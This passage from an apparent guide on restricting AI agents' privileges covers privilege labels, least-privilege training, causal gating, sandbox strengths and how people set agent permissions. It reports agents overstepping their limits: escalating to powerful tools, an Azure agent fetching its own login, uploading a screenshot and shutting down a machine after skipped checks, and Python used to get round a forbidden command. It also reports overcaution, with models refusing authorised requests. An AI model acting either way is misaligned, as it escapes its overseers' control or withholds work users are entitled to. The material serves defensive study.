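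The October study compared the instruction with an unenforced label on each tool, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model in the study, as percentages of scenarios.

| What the agent received | Over-privileged choice | Any use of a powerful tool | Completed | Completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4 | 77.2 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
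| Labels | 19.1 | 73.0 | 94.5 | 21.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 53.5 | 93.0 | 39.5 |
| Both | 2.9 | 39.3 | 90.4 | 51.1 |

Labels halved over-privileged choices but barely changed how often the agent finished without a powerful tool. They mostly delayed the escalation. In a scenario about publishing an article, the unlabelled agent tried one standard tool and then escalated. With labels, it tried all three standard tools once and then called the same powerful tool. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked. The agent probably retried because the instruction, unlike the labels, recommends it.

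The labels' content mattered. Notes in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time didn't significantly reduce over-privileged choices on any model, and increased them on two. On two small models, labels still worked when 30 per cent of their values were random. This helps a deployer who labels tools imperfectly, but also suggests that an agent will follow a wrong label. The deployer should therefore write the labels, since a tool's publisher could understate its privilege.

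The effect of these measures on task completion varied by model. The instruction raised GPT-5.2's completion rate from 66.9 to 73.7 per cent. Labels cut Llama-3.1-8B's from 82.0 to 45.2 per cent, because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool, but without these measures it completed only 19.9 per cent of scenarios. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which is safe but leaves the user to finish the task.

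### Training for restraint

General safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from choosing more access than they need, since refusing harmful requests is a different skill from choosing the less privileged of two permitted tools. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged tool selection rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

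They then trained three small Qwen models to prefer low-privilege tools. The models first learned from worked examples and then practised in simulated scenarios. An agent earned a reward of 1 for finishing with standard tools alone and −1 for using a powerful tool before trying every standard one. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged selection fell to 27.0 per cent. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool choice fell by about three points at most. However, an agent that escalated after trying every standard tool once still earned 0.3, so some of the improvement may come from agents escalating later, as with the labels.

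The training may also not carry over to unfamiliar tools. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks with penalties for excess authority. The share of their own held-out tasks that it completed safely rose from 64.4 to 98.5 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged selection on ToolPrivBench barely changed, from 45.2 to 45.0 per cent. Training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.1 per cent, and adding the instruction lowered it to 26.7. Completion didn't fall. Tu and Tu conclude that such training complements permission checks and sandboxes but can't replace them. Many deployers can't retrain the model they use, so they depend on its developer for this remedy.

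### Hiding the powerful tool

Causal gating removes the choice by showing the agent a risky tool only when the task needs it and someone or something trustworthy has authorised it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give each tool a contract that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk and any authorisation it requires. Ordinary software uses the contracts to find a route from the current state to the goal, choosing the route with the lowest score:

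$$\text{score} = \sum_i c_i + \lambda \sum_i r_i$$

Here *c* is 1 for each step, and *r* is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one. The deployer sets λ, the weight on risk. A one-step route through a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ and a safe six-step route scores 6, so the safe route has the lower score and is preferred once λ exceeds 1.25. The agent sees only the tools for the next step, and a risky tool stays hidden until it is authorised. For example, an agent replying to an email sees the sending tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

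Iyer and Babu tested seven models with planted instructions to use high-risk tools. With causal gating, the models never made the high-risk call and still completed every task that required an authorised risky action. With a similar filter that ignored risk, they made the high-risk call in 25 per cent of trials. Gating used about 17 per cent more tokens (the units of text that models process).

The design almost guarantees the zero attack rate, because an agent can't call a tool that the host doesn't offer or accept. The completion rate is more informative, but it comes from simulated tasks with contracts that Iyer and Babu wrote. A poor choice of λ can also block legitimate work. At 0.5, the software planned routes through risky shortcuts that the gate then blocked, and half the tasks that required authorisation failed. When attackers could forge the authorisation, the attack rate went back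 to 25 per cent. Like the task-based policies described earlier, gating doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool that the task needs.

Iyer and Babu didn't test gating on ToolPrivBench. It should help there, because the software reveals a more powerful tool only when new facts call for it, and a temporary error produces no new facts.

### Whether agents know where the limit is

An agent can't request only the access it needs if it doesn't know what the task requires. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) had models write the file permissions for 120 terminal tasks before doing them. Leading models often left out permissions the task needed while granting sensitive ones it didn't. With more reasoning, each model became more consistent in its own type of error, granting either too much access or too little. Having the model first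 simulate the task to find every access it might need, and then check each one, reduced successful attacks on every model tested. It also improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8 per cent for models that tended to be too strict.

Often the user hasn't stated the limit. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs with underspecified requests crossed at least one boundary. The agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that an action could do widespread damage, so a deployer shouldn't expect an agent to become more careful by itself as the stakes rise.

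Stating the rules can greatly reduce out-of-scope actions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. When the researchers reran the tasks with explicit rules, none of the three coding agents proposed an out-of-scope action. But when Li and colleagues gave models a skill document with written limits and asked which tools to use, the models failed on 45.2 to 66.6 per cent of requests. Li and colleagues' scoring counted any tool outside the minimum set as over-privilege, even a harmless one. Clear rules are worth writing, but the evidence is too mixed for a deployer to rely on them to prevent out-of-scope actions.

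Relying on the model's judgement also means that some legitimate work doesn't get done. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of identical requests, one authorised and one not. Even when the models could see who had written each document and what the session permitted, they failed to carry out an average of 37 per cent of the authorised requests. When they gave a reason, they most often said that the material was sensitive. A check outside the model that blocks unauthorised calls can't make an overcautious agent carry out authorised requests.

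### How much to leave to the agent

A deployer can start by having the host retry failed calls before passing on the error, so that the agent sees fewer temporary errors. None of these studies tested such retries, but the runs without failures suggest that they would prevent many escalations, at least with small models. Retries suit reads and other calls that are safe to repeat, but a repeated payment might go through twice.

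Even with both the labels and the instruction, GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool in 2.4 per cent of scenarios. At that rate, an agent that met similar failures in 1,000 tasks would use one about 24 times. How far to rely on the agent's restraint therefore depends on what one wrong choice could do. Twenty-four overwrites of payroll records would be far too many, but if the tool only skips a notification in a test system, someone can find those cases in the log and correct them.

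For low-stakes tools, the instruction and labels are therefore a reasonable control, provided the deployer checks the logs. At moderate stakes, the host should hide the powerful tool until the task needs it and authorisation arrives from a source that can't be forged through the agent's inputs. If a single unnecessary use could cause severe or irreversible harm and a weaker tool can do the job, the deployer should leave out the powerful tool and withhold its credential from the agent. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. This holds only if the agent can't find another copy.

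Some tasks need the powerful tool. The deployer can run those separately, with a short-lived credential, limits on the tool's arguments and a review before the action takes effect. The university's assistant would then keep the ordinary enrolment tools but lose the force-entry command. It would retry during a brief fault and report a longer one to the registrar, who can use the command if the student can't wait.

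## Choosing how far to isolate the agent

An agent can do damage even with a permission that its task needs. Suppose a coding assistant is allowed to run a project's tests. That permission covers any code in the tests, including a line that a stranger has added to wipe the home directory. Isolating the agent in a sandbox limits what a command can reach once it is running. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that permission checks happen before a command runs and rely largely on the command's text. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process and everything it starts, so the limit holds even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

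### What to close off

By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and Claude Code's sandbox works similarly. Both also protect some files inside the project, such as the agent's own settings, because a command that could edit them might give the agent more access. But Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read the whole computer by default, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so the user has to name them.

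Network limits matter most where the agent sees secrets, because an open connection lets it send them to anyone. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists plain-text secrets and missing limits on outgoing traffic among four failures that the company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, kept finding in agents over six months.

The usual network limit is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested hostname against the list and forwards or refuses the connection. Claude Code's list starts empty, and by default the user has to approve each new host. Codex starts with the network off, and a user who turns it on has to enable the proxy separately, or commands can connect anywhere. OpenAI manages the list centrally for its own staff (OpenAI, 2026).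 For them, Codex can reach expected destinations, can't reach a named text-sharing site, and needs approval for unfamiliar domains.

An allowlist controls which sites the agent can contact but not what it sends them. Anthropic warns that a broad entry such as github.com can let data out, and Claude Code's proxy doesn't examine encrypted traffic by default. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox whose rules can also check the type of request and the exact address within a site. Such rules could let an agent download a package but not upload a file. To apply them to encrypted connections, the sandbox's proxy has to decrypt the traffic first, and someone has to configure the sandboxed programs to trust the proxy.

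A site the agent is allowed to reach may accept stolen data, so it is safer to keep secrets out of the agent's environment. During set-up, the cloud version of Codex can use the network and the user's secrets to install what the project needs. It then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access.

Some agents have to log in to a service while they work. For these, *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) uses placeholders. The agent sees a meaningless string in place of the key, and a proxy swaps in the real key only on requests to the services that key is for. Claude Code offers a similar option. The agent can then use the key but can't copy it, though it can still do anything the key permits at that service.

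The deployer also chooses whether the agent works on live data or a copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that attempted migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a production database. Isolating the agent's computer wouldn't prevent this if the agent could still reach the production database and log in, but giving it access only to a copy would.

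Code is easy to copy, so an agent can work on a copy of the project instead of the original. Tracekit Box puts a copy in the sandbox, leaves out credential files, and returns the agent's changes as a patch. A separate program approves or rejects each file before anything reaches the original. Sandlock captures a command's changes so the user can preview them before keeping or discarding them. Version control already provides some of this protection, and OpenAI advises giving Codex its own branch.

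Databases are harder to isolate because a copy of customer records is as confidential as the original. A test database should therefore hold invented or masked records, although the agent may then miss a fault that appears only in real data. Some effects can't be confined to a copy. For example, an email sent from a test environment still reaches its recipient.

### Five strengths of isolation

How well isolation protects the host computer depends largely on the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices.

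A process-level sandbox is the lightest option. Commands run on the user's ordinary system, and the kernel blocks their access to forbidden files and connections. Anthropic rates the set-up effort for Claude Code's built-in version as minimal on macOS and low on Linux. This version is off by default, and if it can't start, commands run without it unless the user has changed a setting. It covers only shell commands, so the agent's file tools and MCP servers run outside it. Anthropic doesn't consider it sufficient for fully unattended work and offers a separate runtime, still a preview, that wraps the whole agent. Docker doesn't work inside the built-in sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from it even to permitted hosts.

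A container gives the whole agent its own file system and processes but shares the host's kernel. It keeps the agent away from files and accounts that the owner hasn't connected to the container. Anthropic advises checking which folders the agent can write to, which credentials it can reach and where it can connect. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with Codex's own sandbox off, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's login, so it recommends this setup only for trusted code. Containers are easiest to adopt where a company already uses them.

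Some containers have their own kernel layer. gVisor, for example, handles a container's requests in a kernel that runs as ordinary software, which reduces the container's direct contact with the host's kernel. According to Wang and Zheng, this slows system calls and causes compatibility problems with some build tools.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can install packages and change system settings inside it without altering the host's. Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that Amazon's cloud business uses microVMs to run customers' untrusted code. Virtual machines are awkward for work that needs a graphics processor. The design in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) uses a full virtual machine by default and switches to a container for such work. A virtual machine also doesn't protect anything connected to it. SideKernel automatically connects the user's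 current folder, so the agent can still destroy everything in that folder.

The strongest option is a separate machine, such as a rented cloud server, with separate accounts for the agent. It suits agents that operate a screen. When Claude Code operates a screen, it works on the user's actual desktop, outside the sandbox. The separate accounts matter as much as the machine, because an agent on a cloud server with the user's GitHub login can delete the same branches as one on the user's laptop. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends separate environments for workloads that must not share data. Someone has to maintain the accounts, pay for the machine and move work to and from it.

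The table combines approximate start-up times from Wang and Zheng with ratings from Anthropic, which depend on correct set-up.

| Option | Start-up | Isolation strength | Slowdown while running | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level sandbox | 6–30 ms | Good | Very low | Low |
| Container (Docker) | 300 ms | Depends on set-up | Low | Medium |
| Container with gVisor | 200 ms | Excellent | Medium to high | Medium |
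| MicroVM (Firecracker) | 100 ms | Excellent | High | Medium to high |

The 6 ms figure is for Sandlock, which is Wang and Zheng's own system. A delay of 300 ms is noticeable if the agent starts a new container for each of several dozen commands a minute, but trivial if it keeps one container for an hour. The table also makes the order of strength look stricter than it is. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but doesn't rank macOS's process-level sandbox against them, because which is stronger depends on the threat. Isolation of any strength can fail, so it doesn't justify giving an agent access it doesn't need.

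### An agent that has to touch production

Copies are of limited use to an agent that repairs live systems. Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and fixes faults in cloud services. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe how they rebuilt the agent after a year in production.

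They report four incidents, none of which involved an attacker:

- When the agent's GitHub login expired, it worked out from its own source code how to request another, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials.
- It had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a public text-recognition service that nobody had vetted.
- It found a customer's credential in a code repository and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.
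- It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier, safe one.

In the original design, the model's code ran on the same machine as the software that enforced policy and fetched credentials, so the agent could read and potentially alter its own controls. Microsoft moved the tools and model-written code into a microVM for each agent and kept policy and credentials outside. Programs in the microVM, such as Git, now receive a handle instead of a real credential. A proxy exchanges the handle for a short-lived credential that works once, for one operation at one destination. The agent's tools, memory and credentials depend on the role of the person asking, so a junior user can't use the agent to gain an administrator's privileges.

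Moving the login process out of the agent's reach addresses the GitHub incident, and blocking unapproved destinations would have stopped the upload. The saved credential is harder to deal with, because an agent that investigates a repository has to read it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model sees them. Isolation wouldn't have prevented the shutdown, because the agent had the authority to do it and a network rule can't distinguish a justified shutdown from a mistaken one. For now, the agent can read freely, needs approval to change anything, and can't delete.

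Mehta and Agarwal describe the approach but give no incident rates from before and after the redesign, so we can't tell from the case how well it works. The article also describes a network that blocks outgoing traffic by default, but Microsoft's network guide lists unrestricted access as the default mode and recommends it only for short-term test environments without sensitive data. So a customer who never changes the setting might not be protected against another upload.

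### When every connection opens a hole

The main objection to sandboxes, which Anthropic states in its article on auto mode, is that each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host breaks the isolation. A coding agent may need packages, documentation, a test database and somewhere to push its code, and after enough of these exceptions the sandbox may not block much that matters.

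Users may also give up on isolation. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, and the 33 who had tried a sandbox complained most about networking, rebuilding their usual set-up and sharing files. Of the 35 who had never used one, about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, while 60 per cent had never considered using one. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's own professional and university circles, so the survey is only weak evidence about users in general.

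Better design can remove some of this friction. SideKernel starts in the user's current folder, shares the existing Claude login and connects network ports automatically. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests for features related to the survey's complaints, while three similar products passed 12. Prasakis built SideKernel and wrote the tests, which check whether a feature exists, not whether it is easy to use. A sandbox can also save effort, because Claude Code can run commands inside it without asking permission. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, cites Anthropic's internal finding that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent.

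Exceptions can also be temporary. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can name the hosts a command needs, and a second model reviews them along with the command. Approved hosts stay reachable only while that command runs. Sandlock can cut off the network once an agent has finished installing packages. It can also divide a task into stages so that no stage both reads strangers' text and has network access. This breaks up Willison's dangerous combination without removing any capability from the task as a whole.

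If one tool can't work inside the sandbox, excluding that tool is better than turning the sandbox off. The exclusion should be narrow, because in Claude Code an excluded command runs with the user's full access. An organisation can lock the main settings, but if it refuses exceptions people need for their work, they may switch to an agent it doesn't manage.

The objection is strongest for connections to powerful services. Access to a company's own package store adds little risk, but a writable connection to the production database allows much of the harm the sandbox was meant to prevent. The actions each exception allows therefore belong on the list used to rate the stakes.

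### A rule for choosing

A reasonable rule is to choose the starting level of isolation based on the stakes, then raise it if the agent reads content or runs code that a stranger could have written.

| Stakes | Trusted content only | Untrusted content |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Process-level sandbox | Container, or a sandbox around the whole agent |
| Moderate | Container | Container with its own kernel layer, or a microVM |
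| High | MicroVM | Separate machine and accounts |

At every level, an agent that can reach secrets needs an allowlist and, where possible, placeholders for its credentials. It should work on a copy whenever the task allows. Under this rule, a moderate-stakes coding agent that works only on a company's own code could run in a container, but it should move to a microVM or something similar before it starts reading bug reports from the public.

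The rule is most useful for agents that run code. The office manager's email assistant may never run a command, and the main danger is that it sends the wrong message through a service it is allowed to use. Running it on a separate machine would do almost nothing to prevent that, so the firm would still need the limits on recipients or the approval step.

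## How people actually set agent permissions

Most of the controls described so far can be turned off, often by the person using the agent. A developer who tires of approving commands can disable the approvals or write a rule that allows a whole class of commands. If people loosened these controls only when little was at stake, a deployer could safely leave the choice to them. Usage data, two surveys and an experiment, all from 2026, suggest that people consider the stakes when they review a request, but that their settings often follow habit and convenience.

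### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws partly on logs from Claude Code, which at the time asked before each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval, in which no action needs a person's approval, about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. The gradual increase is consistent with trust building slowly, though some users may only have been changing the settings to match preferences they already had.

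Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic thinks that newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people still oversee the agent as they gain experience, but in a different way.

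The reading is plausible, but interrupting is a weak protection against serious harm. It can't restore a file the agent has already deleted, and it requires somebody to be watching. That is easy for the median turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Most interruptions also seem to have had little to do with danger. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause, the most common was the user wanting to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

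### Whether riskier actions get less autonomy

The same study covers agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models. Claude rated 998,481 of their tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means an error would have no consequences and 10 means it could do substantial harm. It also rated autonomy, from following explicit instructions to operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. The table shows some of the groups with unusually high risk or autonomy.

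| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

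These rows come from two lists, one of the riskiest groups and one of the most autonomous. Picking the extremes of two scores makes them look opposed even if they are unrelated, so the low autonomy for medical records and high autonomy for meeting reminders don't establish a trade-off. Across all groups, Anthropic describes the region of high risk and high autonomy as "sparsely populated but not empty". People may be keeping risky actions under closer control, but the region would look sparse even if they weren't, because risky actions were rare. Risk scores clustered near the bottom of the scale, while autonomy varied widely.

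The scores have other problems. The key-stealing code in the top row probably came from security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. Claude also judged each call separately, so the scores don't reflect permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

The study's reassuring figures also need careful reading. About 80 per cent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. Only 0.8 per cent of calls looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

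Human involvement appeared to fall as tasks became more complex, from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. This is the wrong direction for safety, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to do damage, though complexity isn't the same as stakes. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, how much people supervise an agent depends partly on how tedious supervision is, regardless of the possible harm.

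### Why people accept nearly every prompt

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's first article on auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many prompts.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, since most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic accepts this, but points out that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. Still, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while they have little reason to reject a request to run the test suite. An experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command is much better evidence of inattention.

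Approval prompts are also frequent enough to be a nuisance. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by coding agents inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have stopped for approval under manual settings. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in an afternoon would interrupt its user 36 times. Trębacz and colleagues saw some people respond by switching to a mode without technical limits, some by writing rules that are far too broad, and some by approving commands they don't fully understand.

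Anthropic's settings data from June 2026 shows how common the first two are among people who use Claude Code from the command line. An allow rule is a standing setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. Of active command-line users, 49.5 per cent had written one by hand for Bash, the program that runs typed commands. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent allowed any command and another 43 per cent had rules nearly as broad. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule by hand wrote a very broad one. The share with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

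Many users also avoid prompts without writing any rules. Some 62 per cent had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, which skips the prompts, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to use that mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine. Bypass mode may suit the stakes of a session in such an environment if it contains no valuable credentials, but the figures don't separate these sessions from those on ordinary laptops.

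Anthropic and OpenAI both published their findings in articles promoting automatic review, where a second model allows or blocks actions instead of a person. Each company therefore had a reason to make manual approval look bad. But their accounts of what users do match, and both include the same careless rule about Python.

### Why "allow Python" allows almost anything

The rule `Bash(python:*)` approves any command that starts with the word "python". A user who adds it to stop prompts about one harmless script has also approved every other Python program the agent could write, because Python runs whatever code it receives. The command can name a script the agent wrote a second earlier or contain the code itself, and that code can delete a folder, upload a password file or start another program.

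The rule also lets the agent get around stricter ones. Suppose the user has forbidden `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. Claude Code checks the text of a command, so it blocks one that begins with "rm" but allows one that runs a Python script to delete the same files, because that command begins with "python". Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule forbidding a command isn't a security boundary around the program it names. A sandbox would still confine the script.

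Users can easily create a rule like this without much thought. When a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves the rule and applies it in every later session in that repository. (Approval to modify files lasts only until the session ends.) UpGuard (2026), a security company, explains in an analysis of Claude Code settings that a saved rule has to be broad enough to cover the next command, which will be similar but rarely identical. If the command runs an interpreter, a rule that broad can allow any code to run.

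UpGuard collected 18,470 settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. Of these, 14.5 per cent let the agent run any Python command, and 14.4 per cent let it run any command for Node, which runs JavaScript. The agent could delete files with `rm` under 22.2 per cent of them and push code to a remote repository under 19.7 per cent. Only 1.1 per cent contained a rule forbidding anything. People normally keep these files private, so the sample may over-represent careless developers or hobby projects. The figures for interpreters are lower than Anthropic's, perhaps because UpGuard counted files rather than users, and a user with one bad rule may have several projects without it.

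A vendor can fix some broad rules by narrowing what they cover. UpGuard found that 29 per cent of files allowed any use of `find`, a search command that can also delete files and run other programs. According to the current documentation, a general rule for `find` no longer approves deleting files or running other programs. The same fix wouldn't work for Python, because Python exists to run arbitrary code. Even a rule for one named script gives less protection than it appears to if the agent can edit the script before running it.

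### What developers say they do

Settings show what people have allowed but not why, so it helps to ask them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67 per cent among developers who reviewed code less carefully, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

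Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished program. Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were a partial exception. They less often gave unchecked approval to four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Perhaps the code changes give them something concrete to check.

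Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven activities, on a scale from 1 to 5. More than half gave a 4 or 5 for testing, but only 34 per cent did for planning. Even so, the ratings varied much more by developer than by activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation, while differences between activities explained 2.1 per cent.

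The result shows that developers have no shared idea of how much freedom to give an agent for each kind of work, but it doesn't show that they ignore the stakes. "Testing" might mean running checks on a pocket calculator or on a hospital's payment system. About 70 per cent of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it could come from developers adjusting autonomy to the circumstances of their own projects.

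Two other findings suggest that developers do not always match their oversight to the stakes. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none.

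Wu and colleagues found that the odds of approving without close review were 2.76 times as high among people aware of a problem. They had adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. The result doesn't establish that learning about incidents makes people careless, because the survey took place at a single time. Some respondents may have witnessed a problem because they approved carelessly. Others may have moved their attention from prompts to watching the agent's output, which 57 per cent said they did. Still, awareness alone didn't produce careful approval, so a warning email is unlikely to help much.

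Developers who gave agents more freedom also did not compensate with other protections. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard and found no significant link between autonomy and safeguard use in any of them. Only 20 per cent of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Participants in a second study reported taking more care. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6 per cent said they do so for unexpected requests. Most said they would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7 per cent) or full administrator access (56.1 per cent). Over 80 per cent were more willing to grant a permission in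 an isolated environment. These practitioners consider much the same factors as a formal rating of the stakes would include.

When Salerno and colleagues asked how people handle ordinary permission prompts, only 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, while 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet when asked about attention in more general terms, 70.1 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions. The interviews suggest that frequent prompts and tight deadlines make careful reading harder. One developer said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, described reading nothing, checking that it ran and shipping it.

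### An experiment with people outside software

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software, using everyday tasks such as email, travel and shopping. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

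One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten, including every one that overreached, to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

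Standing rules protected people least, even though they let users set limits calmly in advance. The group with standing rules blocked about 40 per cent of overreach, compared with 60 per cent for the group that approved every action. Yan puts the adjusted difference at 20.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The group with rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they took time to write, and the total time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

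Participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Nearly half chose it for all four categories. When the assistant asked, participants usually agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under this design, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The table shows how often participants approved each action when prompted.

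| Overreach action | Every action needs approval | Standing rules, when "ask" applied |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

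The right-hand column leaves out people who had chosen "never", who were probably the most cautious, so some of the gap comes from selection. Selection can't explain all of it, because if we count every "never" as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, 60 per cent of overreach ran in the group that wrote rules, against 40 per cent in the group that had to approve every action. Fatigue doesn't explain the gap, because the people who approved more had seen fewer prompts. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already made the important decisions, but the experiment can't test that.

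Choosing "ask" was reasonable because the categories were coarse. A rule against spending money would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. Outside private information, the six "never" rules that participants wrote blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 that the task needed. No required action touched private information, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything the task needed. Participants could not have known this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". They then approved about 70 per cent of the requests to read bank transactions and private messages.

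Some of these approvals may have been sensible. A traveller might be glad of $12 insurance when offered it, even if the assigned task didn't include it. Other approvals contradicted what participants had said minutes before. In 56 cases, a prompt concerned an overreach action that the participant had said an assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. All three groups still reported feeling highly in control, so a user's satisfaction with a permission system is poor evidence that it protects them.

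Nobody in the study risked a real bank account, and the simulated day took only a couple of minutes. Assignment was also not fully random, because after the first 100 submissions Yan recruited more people only for the standing rules, to even out the groups. Among the original participants the gap was larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had written rules. The experiment compares three complete designs, so it doesn't show that standing rules are harmful in general. Narrower categories might have produced more decisive rules.

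### Careful judgement, careless settings

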